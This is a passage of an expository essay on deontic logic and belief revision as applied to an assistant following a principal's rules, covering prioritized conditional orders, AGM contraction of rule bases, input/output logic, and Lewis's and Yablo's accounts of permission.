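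He finds the same pattern in reasoning about beliefs. You remember from physics that lightning won't strike a person inside a car, the coroner tells you that lightning struck a man, and your neighbour says the man must have been drinking and driving. You would doubt the neighbour, whom you trust least, and keep the other two beliefs.

Hansen's verdict on the party is convincing, but it doesn't carry over to every set of rules with this form. Suppose a principal gives an assistant three rules about complaints, in rising order of importance:

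1. When a complaint arrives, log it.
2. When a complaint arrives, do not contact the customer.
3. When a complaint is in the log, write to the customer the same day to acknowledge it.

Optimization keeps the second and third rules and drops the first. The assistant leaves the complaint out of the log and so never has to acknowledge it. Few principals would want this. They would expect the assistant to log the complaint and write to the customer, as it does under Reduction.

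The two cases differ in the purpose of the highest-ranked rule. The mother objects to a combination of two acts, and giving up either one would satisfy her equally. The rule about acknowledgements creates a duty once a complaint is in the log, and an assistant that leaves the log empty to avoid that duty is evading the rule. Both rules have the form "if a, then do x" and both rank first, so neither their form nor their ranking distinguishes them.

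A principal can express the difference in the wording. If the mother's rule were the unconditional "never both drink and drive", it would apply from the start under every procedure. The friend's request would come next, and the two together would exclude the drink. All three procedures would then give Hansen's answer. Reduction would still give the right result for the complaints, so a specification could use it if the principal reliably wrote bans on combinations as unconditional rules. But people often write "if you drink, don't drive" when they mean "never both", and someone would have to notice this before adding the rule to the rule base.

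### When one order triggers another

The ranking determines which of two conflicting orders prevails once both apply, but not whether the captain's order can make the colonel's order apply while the radiator is still cold. All three procedures assume it can. Logicians call this step deontic detachment. If you ought to do a, and there is a rule that whoever does a ought to do x, then you ought to do x.

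Hansen reports that there is no agreement on whether deontic detachment is admissible. David Makinson argues for it and Sven Ove Hansson against it. In Hansen's example, your job requires you to develop novel methods. If you develop them, you owe it to yourself to apply for a bonus, and if you don't, you must not apply. Deontic detachment implies that you ought to apply for the bonus, which seems odd because you may never develop any methods. Defenders reply that you ought to develop the methods *and* apply. They compare the conclusion to the inference from "put on your parachute and jump" to "jump", a variant of Ross's puzzle about posting or burning the letter.

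The reply is fair as a point of logic, but an agent that acted on "apply for the bonus" alone would make a mistake. The agent needs to know that one obligation depends on whether it fulfills another, and a plain list of derived obligations doesn't show that.

If orders could be triggered only by facts, O'Reilly would at first have just the captain's and the major's orders to follow. He would turn the heating on and keep the window shut, and the colonel's order would then apply and outrank the major's. Once the heating is on, all three procedures require an open window. Under Greedy and Reduction, the colonel's order comes first and blocks the major's. Under Optimization, O'Reilly keeps the colonel's order and has to drop the major's. The procedures therefore differ only on whether he should turn the heating on, knowing what will follow, and there would be no puzzle if the captain had turned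 it on himself before O'Reilly came in.

Liao and colleagues show that, when no two norms have the same rank, Greedy amounts to judging a chain of norms by its weakest link and Reduction to judging it by its last link. In the chain that leads to the open window, the captain's order is the weakest link and the colonel's is the last. Ranking individual rules therefore doesn't settle which of these two ways of comparing chains a principal wants.

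### Exceptions, ideals and expectations

The ranking of rules has to come from outside the rules, but we can tell which rule is more specific by comparing their conditions. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026), the logician Xavier Parent proposes a semantics that uses two separate orderings to handle specific exceptions. He builds on an older approach that ranks possible worlds from better to worse. On that approach, "if a, it ought to be that x" is true when x holds in all the best worlds in which a holds.

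Horty used three rules of etiquette to raise a problem for the older approach: don't eat with your fingers, put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers. The first rule implies that nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall, and the third implies that everybody does in the best worlds where asparagus is served. So asparagus isn't served in any of the best worlds overall, which means that you ought not to be served it. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. An earlier account by James Delgrande avoids it, but only by losing the general rule against eating with your fingers, which logicians call the drowning effect. This loss would be a serious defect in an agent's records, because anyone checking whether the agent complied with a rule needs the rule to be there.

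Parent's remedy is to rank worlds by how good they are and, separately, by how normal they are.

- *Ideality* depends on which obligations a world violates. An obligation does not count as violated in a world where a more specific obligation overrides it. Eating asparagus with your fingers is therefore no worse than eating something else with a fork.
- *Normality* depends on which expectations a world contradicts, such as "people are not normally served asparagus" or "in a restaurant they normally are". Contradicting a more specific expectation makes a world less normal than contradicting a general one.

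"If a, it ought to be that x" is then true when the most normal worlds where a holds include a world with x, and none of them without x is at least as good as that world. The rule against eating with your fingers still holds because the most normal worlds contain no asparagus. When asparagus is served, the napkin rule still applies but the rule against fingers does not. It does not follow that you ought to avoid asparagus.

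A narrower rule does not always override a broader one. In the puzzle about Smith and Jones, the rule about killing gently is narrower than the ban on killing, but it covers what to do after a breach and should not cancel the ban. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) includes a contrasting case, in which you ought not to kill the dog Fido but ought to kill him if he is attacking a child. Parent separates the two kinds of rule with three conditions. One obligation overrides another if the two make incompatible demands, the first applies in strictly narrower circumstances, and those circumstances are compatible with obeying the second. The rule about gentle killing fails the last condition because it applies only once the ban has been broken. The rule about Fido's attack meets it because you can leave him alive while he is attacking a child.

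These conditions do not make the colonel's order override the major's, because "the heating is on" does not imply "it is winter". If we apply Parent's semantics to the three orders without adding any expectations, each outcome in the table violates a different order, so none is better than the others. O'Reilly therefore ought to turn the heating on and ought to leave it off, and he ought to open the window and ought to keep it shut. The semantics allows such conflicts without deontic explosion but doesn't resolve them here. If the colonel had written "in winter, whenever the heating is on, open the window", his order would be narrower than the major's and would override it. O'Reilly would then have to turn the heating on and open the window. The same would be true if the colonel were a private, since rank plays no part in this definition.

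Someone also has to supply the expectations. Parent proves that an overridden obligation does not drown if certain conditions hold, one of which is that the expectations include a statement that each overriding exception is abnormal. For "Answer questions about the merger at any hour" to work as an exception to a broader ban on evening email, the principal would have to add that questions about the merger are unusual, which would stop being true in the week of the merger.

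Agata Ciabattoni and Björn Lellmann's *Sequent Rules for Reasoning and Conflict Resolution in Conditional Norms* (2021) builds both specificity and rank into the rules of proof. A conditional norm yields an obligation only if no more specific or higher-ranked norm conflicts with it. The colonel's authority can therefore count even when his order is not the more specific one, a case that Parent's definition does not account for. The system also suits an agent that has to justify its actions, because the proof shows which competing norms the agent considered.

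## Cancelling a rule that follows from other rules

O'Reilly had to choose which order to break, and all three orders stayed in force whatever he chose. A principal can also cancel a rule, which is harder than it sounds when nobody ever wrote the unwanted rule down. Suppose an assistant has two standing rules about files:

1. Invoices are confidential.
2. Confidential files never go to contractors.

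Together, the two rules imply that invoices never go to contractors. A month later the principal says, "Contractors may see invoices." The ban follows from the two rules as long as both remain, and it has no entry of its own in the rule base that the assistant could delete. The new permission prevails over the ban because it is more recent, but recency doesn't determine which of the older rules has to be removed.

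### What the permission removes

Lawyers call the removal of a rule from a body of rules "derogation". *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In explicit derogation, the legislator names the rule to remove, as in "article 56 of Law 1234 is derogated". In implicit derogation, the legislator enacts something inconsistent with earlier rules and leaves others to work out which rules have been removed.

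The principal has derogated implicitly, because the permission mentions neither rule. The assistant could drop rule 1, rule 2 or both, and the choice affects other files. Suppose the rule base also contains "Salary records are confidential" and "Encrypt confidential files".

| Rules kept | May salary records go to contractors? | Must the assistant encrypt invoices? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 only | yes | yes |
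| Rule 2 only | no | no |
| Neither | yes | no |

The principal probably wanted none of these. Someone who lets contractors see invoices probably still wants invoices encrypted and salary records kept from contractors. The assistant could do this by keeping rule 1 and changing rule 2 to "Confidential files other than invoices never go to contractors", but then it would be writing a rule as well as deleting one.

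Maranhão and colleagues give an example of the same pattern from Brazil. One rule makes Brasília the capital, and another requires the Federal Administration to be in the capital. The legislator then enacts a rule that the Administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. Removing the requirement to be in the capital leaves Brasília as the capital, but a budget rule might still give Brasília money to maintain federal offices that are now in Rio. Removing the rule about Brasília does not make Rio the capital, yet naming any city other than Rio would bring the conflict back. Removing both rules leaves Brazil with no defined capital, and it becomes uncertain how to apply any other rule that uses the term "capital".

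In both examples, one rule classifies something and the other regulates whatever has that classification. Legal theorists call these constitutive and regulative rules. Dropping "invoices are confidential" affects every regulation about confidential files, while dropping the regulation about contractors also affects every other kind of confidential file.

### From legal codes to the AGM theory

Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson studied such changes to legal codes in papers of 1981 and 1982. Peter Gärdenfors, who had been working on conditional sentences, then joined them, and in 1985 the three published their general theory of contraction and revision, known as the AGM theory after their initials. It became the dominant theory of how a rational person should change beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that it came partly from attempts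 to formalise changes in norms. Authors who later applied it to norms had to modify it extensively.

The theory applies to statements, so we treat each rule as a statement that is true when everyone complies. For any file, let i stand for "it is an invoice", c for "it is confidential" and s for "it goes to a contractor". Rule 1 becomes i → c, rule 2 becomes c → ¬s, and the ban the principal wants to lift is i → ¬s.

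Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from a set of statements A. The AGM theory applies to closures, which are sets K with K = Cn(K). Its contraction of K by p, written K ÷ p, has three steps.

1. Find the remainder set K ⊥ p. Its members, the remainders, are the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. Adding any other member of K to a remainder would make p follow again.
2. Apply a selection function γ, which picks one or more of the remainders, intuitively the ones most worth keeping.
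3. Keep what the selected remainders have in common: K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p).

This is partial meet contraction ("meet" is another word for intersection). If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders and K stays as it is.

The same steps work on a rule base. For the base {i → c, c → ¬s} and the ban i → ¬s, the remainders are {i → c} and {c → ¬s}. Selecting one remainder keeps its rule, while selecting both keeps no rules because the remainders have none in common. These outcomes are the rows of the table about salary records.

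The outcome is less drastic for the closure of the two rules. If i, c and s are the only letters in the language, there are again two remainders, but each contains a weakened version of the rule it omits.

| Selected remainders | What is left of rule 1 | What is left of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The one with rule 1 | all of it | Confidential files other than invoices never go to contractors |
| The one with rule 2 | Invoices that do not go to contractors are confidential | all of it |
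| Both | Invoices that do not go to contractors are confidential | Confidential files other than invoices never go to contractors |

The first row is probably what the principal wanted. Nobody has to write the exception for invoices, because the weaker rule was already in the closure. Maranhão and colleagues point out that contracting a base is simple and safe but sometimes removes too much. They also describe an operation called refinement, which lets a rule base keep the weaker rule too. Once someone has specified "invoice" as the place to split, refinement divides rule 2 into one rule for confidential invoices and another for all other confidential files, then removes the general rule and the one for invoices.

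The assistant could reach a similar result with default rules, by leaving rule 2 as it is and having the permission block it for invoices. Alchourrón objected to such solutions because he thought that when a conclusion fails, somebody has really revised a premise, and that a logic should make the revision visible. His objection has some force for a rule base that the principal needs to read and check, since a rule that includes its exception is easier to understand than one limited by a later entry that it doesn't mention. But the default version is easier to reverse, because rule 2 stays unchanged.

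### What the postulates require

The AGM theory also includes postulates that a contraction should satisfy. In them, K + p denotes expansion, which adds p and all the resulting consequences to K and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).

- *Closure:* K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p). The result contains all of its own consequences.
- *Inclusion:* K ÷ p ⊆ K. Contraction adds nothing.
- *Vacuity:* if p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K. If p was not there, nothing changes.
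- *Success:* if p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p. Unless p is a logical truth, it is gone.
- *Extensionality:* if p and q are logically equivalent, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q. The wording of p makes no difference.
- *Recovery:* K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. Adding p back restores everything that was lost.

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a closed set satisfies these postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. Every row of the last table therefore satisfies all six, so the postulates do not determine which row the assistant should choose.

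The usual definition of revision, which adds a statement and keeps the set consistent, is the Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In the Brazilian case, p is "the Administration is in Rio". The legislator's interpreter first contracts by "the Administration is not in Rio", which requires giving up at least part of one of the older rules, and then adds p. The revised set contains p, is consistent unless p contradicts itself, and loses nothing if there was no conflict. But revision is defined using contraction, so it leaves open the same choice of what to give up.

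The postulates for revision allow discarding everything except the new statement and its consequences whenever there is a conflict. An assistant built that way might drop its rules about salary records and office hours after one surprising instruction about an invoice. Selecting every remainder of a closed set, a seemingly cautious policy because it favours none of them, has this effect when combined with the Levi identity. Logicians have proposed further postulates that protect statements unrelated to the new one, such as those that share no vocabulary with it. These would protect the rules about office hours but not necessarily rule 2, which is about contractors.

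### Where the choice comes from

Two supplementary postulates concern the removal of a conjunction. An operation satisfies both these and the basic six exactly when the selection function γ always picks the best remainders according to a single transitive ranking, which must be supplied separately.

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which reflects how useful a belief is in inquiry. A scientist who has to give up either a law of nature or a single factual statement should generally keep the law, because it explains more. A principal's rules have no obvious counterpart to explanatory power. How much a rule covers could be a reason to keep it or to drop it. Dropping rule 2 affects more kinds of file than dropping rule 1, but a rule that covers many kinds of file is also more likely to need an exception.

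Minimal change does not determine which rule to drop either, since dropping rule 1 and dropping rule 2 each remove one rule. Maranhão and colleagues add that preserving as many rules as possible can give a different result from preserving as many of their consequences as possible.

Courts have faced this choice. In 2014 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held that a WhatsApp conversation stored on a seized phone counts as written communication, so police needed an interception order to read it. In 2016 the same court treated stored messages as data, which police may read with an ordinary search order. Both decisions kept the regulations on searches and interception and gave up a classification, but each gave up a different one. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court instead made an exception to the police's power to search people they arrest, excluding the digital content of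 phones.

Maranhão and colleagues conclude that legal reasoning really is indeterminate and that a formal model should show the alternatives, though they accept that the model also needs criteria for choosing among them. The philosopher David Lewis ran into the same difficulty when he asked what a permission to take a day off cancels.

This is a good defence of the theory as an account of what courts do, but an assistant lacks a court's authority to choose. The choice between rule 1 and rule 2 belongs to the principal. The assistant can still use the candidates, because they differ in consequences that the principal can easily judge. The answers to "Should I still encrypt invoices?" and "Should salary records stay closed to contractors?" are enough to distinguish all the rows of the first table from each other and from the version with an exception. The assistant needs to keep these answers,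 because the postulates cover only a single change and repeated revision raises further questions.

### Recovery and what it brings back

Recovery, the most disputed of the postulates, is meant to prevent needless losses. If adding p back restores everything, the contraction can't have removed much that was unconnected with p. In the encyclopedia's example in favour of recovery, someone stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, then believes it again, and seems to return to her original beliefs.

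The standard objection is that recovery restores too much. You read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you give up the belief that she had a child, and therefore also the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter. Later you learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery implies that you again believe she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel. Eduardo Fermé attributes this to the conditional (x ∨ y) → (x ∧ y), where x means that she had a son and y that she had a daughter. Recovery requires this conditional to survive the contraction, so learning x ∨ y is enough to bring back both beliefs.

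The invoice example also contains such a conditional. Suppose the assistant responded to the permission by selecting the remainder with rule 2, so that invoices were no longer confidential. Later the principal says, "No more invoices to contractors." This instruction is not about confidentiality, but the contracted set still contains "Invoices that do not go to contractors are confidential", so rule 1 returns and the assistant must encrypt invoices again.

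A contraction on the rule base does not have this result. It leaves only rule 2, and adding a ban on sending invoices to contractors does not make invoices confidential. Recovery therefore fails for rule bases, which is welcome in this case. Recovery is harder to avoid for closed sets. Core-retainment sounds weaker, since it requires only that every statement lost contributed in some way to the implication of p, but on closed sets it implies recovery. Severe withdrawal avoids recovery but makes unrelated statements interfere with each other. If a scholar can give up the belief that her car is outside while still believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she cannot do the reverse. According to the July 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, nobody has yet constructed a plausible contraction for closed sets that avoids recovery.

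A principal may sometimes want all the earlier rules back, for example after granting the permission by mistake. The assistant can then restore a saved copy of the earlier rule base. This doesn't require recovery, and it keeps undoing a change separate from issuing a new rule with some of the same content.

### A redundant rule that matters later

Suppose the principal had also written a third rule at the start:

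3. Never send invoices to contractors.

This adds nothing to the closure, so an assistant with rules 1 and 2 has the same obligations in every situation as an assistant with all three. If the principal then narrows the definition of "confidential" to files that contain personal data, which these invoices do not, the first assistant may send invoices to contractors but the second still may not. The encyclopedia calls such bases statically but not dynamically equivalent, because they support the same conclusions now but can support different ones after a change.

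The redundant rule also makes the ban harder to lift. If the principal has forgotten rules 1 and 2 and says, "Delete the rule against sending invoices to contractors," the assistant can remove rule 3 from the list, but the ban still follows from the other two. Sven Ove Hansson's kernel contraction handles such cases by finding the kernels, which are the minimal sets of rules that imply the unwanted consequence. Here they are {rule 3} and {rule 1, rule 2}. An incision function picks at least one rule from each kernel for removal, so rule 3 must go, along with rule 1, rule 2 or both. The assistant therefore needs to know whether the principal wants to lift the ban or only to delete rule 3 from the list.

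Legislators also add redundant rules. Brazil's criminal code implied a particular prohibition through a definition of the age of consent, but the Supreme Court failed to apply it in a controversial decision. In 2009 the legislature wrote the prohibition into the code explicitly. Maranhão and colleagues ask what would happen in a code of this form if legislators later raised the age in the definition. If the code had no explicit rule, the prohibition would extend to the new age. But with an explicit rule, the old prohibition would remain, and lawyers would have to decide whether the new definition applied to criminal law or only to matters such as contracts.

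The theory of closed sets can represent such differences by pairing the same closure with different selection functions. For the two assistants, one function would give the ban on sending invoices independent weight and the other would not. This works formally, but the selection function then has to encode information that was already in the list of explicit rules, so an assistant might as well keep the list.

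Legal philosophers disagree about whether derived rules belong to the law. Andrei Marmor accepts that some of them bind people but does not count them as part of the legal system unless an authority willed their content. Joseph Raz requires the relevant authority to endorse them. Maranhão and colleagues separate being binding from belonging to the system, so a derived obligation can be fully binding without being a rule of the system. This distinction fits the assistant's situation well. Before the permission, the assistant had to withhold invoices from contractors whether or not rule 3 was on the list, but the effect of a later change depended only on the list.

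### Rules as pairs

Treating rules as statements causes a further problem when the principal issues a requirement instead of a permission. Suppose the new instruction is "Invoices must go to contractors", or i → s. The Levi identity requires the assistant to contract first by the negation of this statement, i ∧ ¬s, which means that the file is an invoice and does not go to a contractor. The closure of rules 1 and 2 doesn't contain i ∧ ¬s, so by vacuity the contraction removes nothing, and the assistant adds the new rule. The resulting set is consistent, but it implies both i → s and i → ¬s, and therefore ¬i. The conflict between the instructions thus leads to the conclusion that no file is an invoice.

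Input/output logic, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, avoids this by not treating rules as statements. A norm becomes a pair (a, x), read as "if a, then x is obligatory". If R is a set of norms and a describes the facts, the simplest version of the logic defines the resulting obligations as

out₁(R, a) = Cn(R(Cn(a)))

To apply the formula, the assistant works from the inside out:

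1. It draws all the consequences of the facts.
2. It collects the demand x of every norm whose condition is among those consequences.
3. It draws all the consequences of the collected demands.

Makinson and van der Torre call this simple-minded output. Basic output (out₂) adds reasoning by cases. If x is obligatory when the file is an invoice and also when it is not, then x is obligatory even if nobody has checked whether the file is an invoice. Reusable output (out₃) feeds the results back in as new inputs.

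Simple-minded output cannot derive the ban on sending invoices from the pairs (i, c) and (c, ¬s). Given an invoice, the first norm yields c, but c is not fed back in to trigger the second. Reusable output feeds c back in and so derives ¬s. Maranhão and colleagues prefer to keep constitutive and regulative rules in separate sets. The assistant first applies the classifications, then uses the results, along with the original facts, as input to the regulations. This seems the better representation, because "Invoices are confidential" describes how the principal classifies invoices rather than an obligation to make them confidential.

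### Which results survive

*AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) replaces AGM's statements with rules, written as pairs, and its consequence operation Cn with an input/output logic. No contraction can then satisfy the AGM postulates of closure, inclusion, vacuity, success and recovery together for simple-minded or reusable output, though the five are compatible for basic output.

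A small example shows why recovery fails. Suppose the assistant's only norm is (c, ¬s), and we withdraw the narrower norm (c ∧ i, ¬s), which bans sending confidential invoices to contractors. The general norm has to go too, because it implies the narrower one, but the assistant can keep (c ∧ ¬i, ¬s), which covers all other confidential files. Under simple-minded output, putting the narrower norm back doesn't restore the general one, even though the two norms together cover every confidential file. If the assistant knows only that a file is confidential, it can't infer whether the file is an invoice, so neither norm applies and it has no obligation to withhold the file. Reusable output fails in the same way. Basic output restores the general norm because it lets the assistant reason by cases.

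This failure of recovery matters in practice, despite the objections to recovery. An assistant that uses simple-minded output could send a contractor a confidential file whose type it had not checked, even though the principal had forbidden this for files of every type.

Revision fares better than contraction. Boella and colleagues define it by a version of the Levi identity in which revising by (a, x) means withdrawing (a, ¬x) and then adding (a, x). If the contraction satisfies all the basic postulates except recovery, the resulting revision satisfies all six basic postulates for revision. When told "Invoices must go to contractors", the assistant withdraws (i, ¬s) and adds (i, s), and no longer concludes that there are no invoices. Defining contraction from revision does not work in general for simple-minded or reusable output.

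Audun Stolpe defines derogation as partial meet contraction on a closed set of norms, and amendment by the Levi identity. With simple-minded output, withdrawing one norm can remove another only if the other's condition holds in every situation the withdrawn norm covers. A norm that doesn't apply in those situations contributes nothing to the unwanted obligation, so it stays in every remainder. Lifting the ban on sending confidential invoices to contractors therefore can't affect the assistant's rule about what to do when a client telephones. Unconditional norms apply everywhere, so this limit doesn't protect them. The limit also no longer holds when outputs count as inputs. Lifting the ban on sending invoices can then remove rule 2, even though "it is an invoice" doesn't logically imply "it is confidential".

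Results about explicit rule bases carry over to norms more easily than results about closures. Boella and colleagues show that two of Hansson's theorems on base contraction still hold, and Maranhão and colleagues extend kernel contraction to a pair of lists, one constitutive and one regulative. A contraction can then be allowed to change only the definitions, only the regulations, or both. A principal can therefore settle part of the choice in advance, for instance by telling the assistant never to change a definition to make room for a permission. The assistant would then keep rule 1 when contractors gain access to invoices. But unless the principal also allows it to write exceptions, it would have to drop all of rule 2, and contractors could see the salary records.

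## Permission to take Friday off in Lewis's game of commands

The permission "Contractors may see invoices" was hard to apply because the assistant had to decide which rule on a list to give up. In *A Problem about Permission*, Lewis (1975) represented everything a master has commanded and permitted so far by a single set of possible courses of events instead of a list, and asked how each new command or permission changes that set. He found a simple rule for commands. For permissions, he considered five answers but thought none led to a definite general principle.

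### The rules of the game

The game has a master, a servant (Lewis calls him the Slave) and an onlooker. Two sets of possible worlds matter at each moment. The accessible worlds are those still possible given what has happened so far, so this set shrinks as time passes. The sphere of permissibility contains the worlds that the master's commands and permissions allow. It starts with every world, and the servant tries to keep the actual world inside it.

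!φ ("see to it that φ") is true when φ holds in every world that is both accessible and permissible. ¡φ ("you may φ") is true when φ holds in at least one such world. If the master says either to the servant and it would otherwise be false, the sphere changes to make it true, if any change can. The onlooker can say the same words, but only as a report, which may be mistaken.

Lewis had earlier described commands without using a sphere. The servant kept a list of commands and tried to obey them all, and the master could annul a command by crossing it off. Permissions don't fit this scheme, because one permission may partly undo several commands without fully undoing any of them.

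For commands, the new sphere S′ is the part of the old sphere S in which the servant does as he is told. If ‖φ‖ is the set of worlds where φ is true, then

S′ = S ∩ ‖φ‖

Removing any other accessible world would be gratuitous, since the master has commanded only φ. Adding one would be too, since he hasn't permitted anything. If the master only gives commands, staying inside the sphere amounts to obeying every command on the old list.

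A master who changes his mind needs more than this rule. Suppose he orders the servant at dawn to carry rocks all day, but at noon wants him to do a more urgent job instead. If he simply commanded the new job, intersection would leave no accessible world in the sphere, and the servant could not comply. Lewis blames the master, who should first have permitted the new job and then commanded it. (The Levi identity has the same two steps, with contraction in place of permission.) We could let every such command carry a tacit permission, but Lewis regards this as only a convenience. Either way, a change of orders depends on how permissions work.

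### Why union lets in too much

The mirror image of the rule for commands would add every world in which the servant does what the master has permitted:

S′ = S ∪ ‖φ‖

Suppose the master has ordered the servant to carry rocks every day of the week and never to drink his wine. On Thursday he says, "You may do no work tomorrow." Under the union rule, every world with a free Friday becomes permissible, including worlds where the servant also takes Saturday off and drinks the master's wine on both days. Parsons (2013), in *Permissives and Epistemic Modals*, points out that such a permission would even revoke an order not to kill the master, since the servant could take the day off and kill him. Gutiérrez-Rexach (1997), in *Permission Sentences in Dynamic Semantics*, discusses a similar case for the version of the rule used by the philosopher Hans Kamp, under which "You may go to San Francisco"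 would also permit the hearer to go there and burn the speaker's house.

Lewis keeps three parts of the union rule. The new sphere must contain some accessible world where the servant has Friday free, if there is one. Every world added must be one where the servant has Friday free. Every world that was permissible before must remain so. These conditions don't determine which of the worlds with a free Friday to add, although people seem to know which without being told.

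### Smallest, closest and least forbidden

Lewis rejects the suggestion that the problem with letting in the Saturday holiday is just that it enlarges the sphere more than necessary. Any reasonable enlargement does that, he replies, since the smallest possible one would add a single world and leave the servant no choice about how to spend his day off. Even if he had to spend it in prayer, he could choose when to take a breath. Yablo (2011), in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, adds that the single world might be one in which the servant takes Saturday off too, so the size of the enlargement can't be the real difficulty.

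We might instead add the worlds that most resemble the old ones. But in the old worlds the servant spends Friday carrying rocks, so the most similar holiday is a day lifting weights in the gymnasium. Some other measure of similarity might give the right result, but Lewis thinks that choosing the measure is the original problem again. Yablo objects that a permission should cancel an earlier command cleanly, whereas here the cancelled command still affects what the servant may do on Friday.

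Lewis is more sympathetic to an answer based on near-permissibility, which ranks forbidden worlds by how far they are from being permissible. Before Thursday it was forbidden to take Friday off, but it was worse to take both days off or to drink the wine as well. A servant who can't stay inside the sphere may still try to stay as close to it as possible, and the ranking he uses might also determine which worlds a permission adds. Lewis credits this connection to Robert Stalnaker and thinks it may be right. But commands and permissions presumably change the ranking too, and he has no rule for that. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) adds that the master can change the ranking directly by saying that some forbidden acts are more nearly permissible than others.

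Yablo doubts that the ranking would give the right answer even if we had it. Suppose someone forbids eating animals and later permits eating lobster. Nibbling on a lobster was less forbidden than eating a whole one, so the permission would cover only nibbling.

### What the servant knows about the master's purposes

The master presumably has reasons for his orders, and those reasons may require the servant to work hard and leave the wine alone. A holiday that lasted through Saturday would frustrate his purposes, so on this view the permission does not cover it.

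Lewis replies that if the servant knows what would serve the purposes, he can ignore the master's words and do that, so the commands have no point. If he doesn't know, he can't work out what the permission has made permissible, and his confusion will get in the way of the purposes. Lewis concedes that the servant might know "just enough, and not too much", so that he can interpret a permission but still needs guidance. But he finds it hard to believe that the game is playable and worth playing only when people have struck such "a delicate balance".

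The balance doesn't seem so delicate, because it usually takes less knowledge to see what someone would object to than what they want done next. A new employee may know that the owner wants the wine left alone but have no idea which rocks to move or by when. An assistant that has worked for one principal for a few months is in much the same position.

Purposes are more useful for ruling worlds out than for choosing the best ones. Yablo supposes that the master wants the rocks at the top of a hill. The free Friday that best serves this purpose is one when the servant invites his friends to a game where two teams compete at carrying rocks uphill. An assistant that used the purpose only to rule worlds out would exclude the wine cellar and still allow a day at the beach. But two assistants with different ideas of the principal's purposes would then draw different conclusions from the same words,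 and the principal couldn't predict either conclusion from the text of the rules.

### Striking requirements off a list

The last of Lewis's five answers goes back to a list. Write down requirements that together define the current sphere, strike out whichever ones conflict with the permission, and let the rest define the new sphere. The result depends on how someone writes the list. Before the permission, all three of these lists allow exactly the same worlds:

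| Requirements on the list | In conflict with a free Friday | Result of striking out |
|---|---|---|
| Carry rocks all day on Friday; carry rocks all day on Saturday; the same for the other days; never drink the wine | the requirement for Friday | Friday is free and nothing else changes |
| Carry rocks every morning; carry rocks every afternoon; never drink the wine | both requirements about rocks | Saturday is free too |
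| On Friday, carry rocks all day or drink the wine; the same for the other days; never drink the wine | the requirement for Friday and the ban on wine, but only jointly | if the ban on wine goes, the servant may spend both days drinking |

Like a closure, the sphere doesn't show which rules produced it, so it doesn't determine which list to use. The principal's own wording, which an assistant with a rule base could use, may not give the right list. If the master's words were "Carry rocks every day", the list has a single entry about rocks, and striking it out to allow Friday off frees the rest of the week too. Yablo also notes that once the master has granted one permission, his past commands no longer define the current sphere, so the servant would have to construct a new list before applying the next permission.

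Lewis doubts that any principle could settle every case. He takes an example from Thomas Cornides, who defended a version of the list method. A child hears two commands and then a permission:

1. Play only if you do your homework.
2. Watch television only if you play.
3. You may watch television and not do your homework.

Whether the child may now watch television, skip the homework and not play depends on which command we strike out. If we strike out the first, the child may not, because watching television still requires playing. If we strike out the second, the child may, and a child who skips the homework must not play. The two commands form a chain, like the two rules about confidential files. Asking the principal could settle which of those rules to change, but Lewis thinks that Cornides's case might remain unclear even if we knew everything relevant about the players and their reasons.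 A principle that gave a definite answer here would therefore not be clearly correct.

### Yablo's subtraction

Yablo thinks that the bad results of some lists can help to identify the good ones. He calls a list reasonable if striking out the conflicting entries satisfies the three conditions that Lewis kept from the union rule. The list of mornings and afternoons isn't reasonable, because it also permits the servant to work on Friday and rest on Saturday, and the master has permitted only a free Friday. Nor is this one:

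- Carry rocks every morning if you do so any afternoon.
- Carry rocks every afternoon if you do so every morning.
- Carry rocks some afternoon.

Together, these commands require work all week, but each alone is compatible with taking Friday off. So none is struck out, and the servant still has to work on Friday.

Yablo proves that any reasonable list is equivalent to a pair of commands. One forbids exactly what the master now permits, and the other, ψ, is compatible with it:

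S = ‖¬φ‖ ∩ ‖ψ‖

The permission removes the first command, so the new sphere is ‖ψ‖. We know S and φ, but more than one ψ fits the equation. "Work every day except Friday" fits, and so does "Work every day except Friday, and lift weights on Friday if you don't carry rocks".

To choose between them, Yablo looks at why a world was impermissible. His rule subtracts the ban from the old sphere:

S′ = S − ‖¬φ‖

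A formerly impermissible world remains impermissible if there was a reason against it that could have held even if the servant had obeyed the ban on taking Friday off. Suppose he takes both Friday and Saturday off. His absence on Saturday is a reason against this world, and he could have been absent on Saturday after working on Friday, so the world remains impermissible. If he takes only Friday off, the only reason against the world is that he didn't work on Friday. That reason couldn't have held if he had obeyed the ban, so the world becomes permissible.

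| How the servant spends the time | Union | Similarity | Yablo |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beach on Friday, at work on Saturday | allowed | not allowed | allowed |
| Lifting weights on Friday, at work on Saturday | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Off work on both days | allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| In the wine cellar on Friday, at work on Saturday | allowed | not allowed | not allowed |

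The rule gives the intended answer in every row, but some of its results elsewhere are surprising. A world becomes permissible only if no reason against it remains and there is a reason in its favour that is compatible with the old ban. Suppose the master orders the servant to carry exactly one shovel and keep it clean, then permits him not to carry exactly one. If the servant carries no shovel, nothing counts against him, but there is no clean shovel to count in his favour. Yablo says that this world is neither permissible nor impermissible. An assistant that used his rule would need a third status for such acts and an instruction for handling them.

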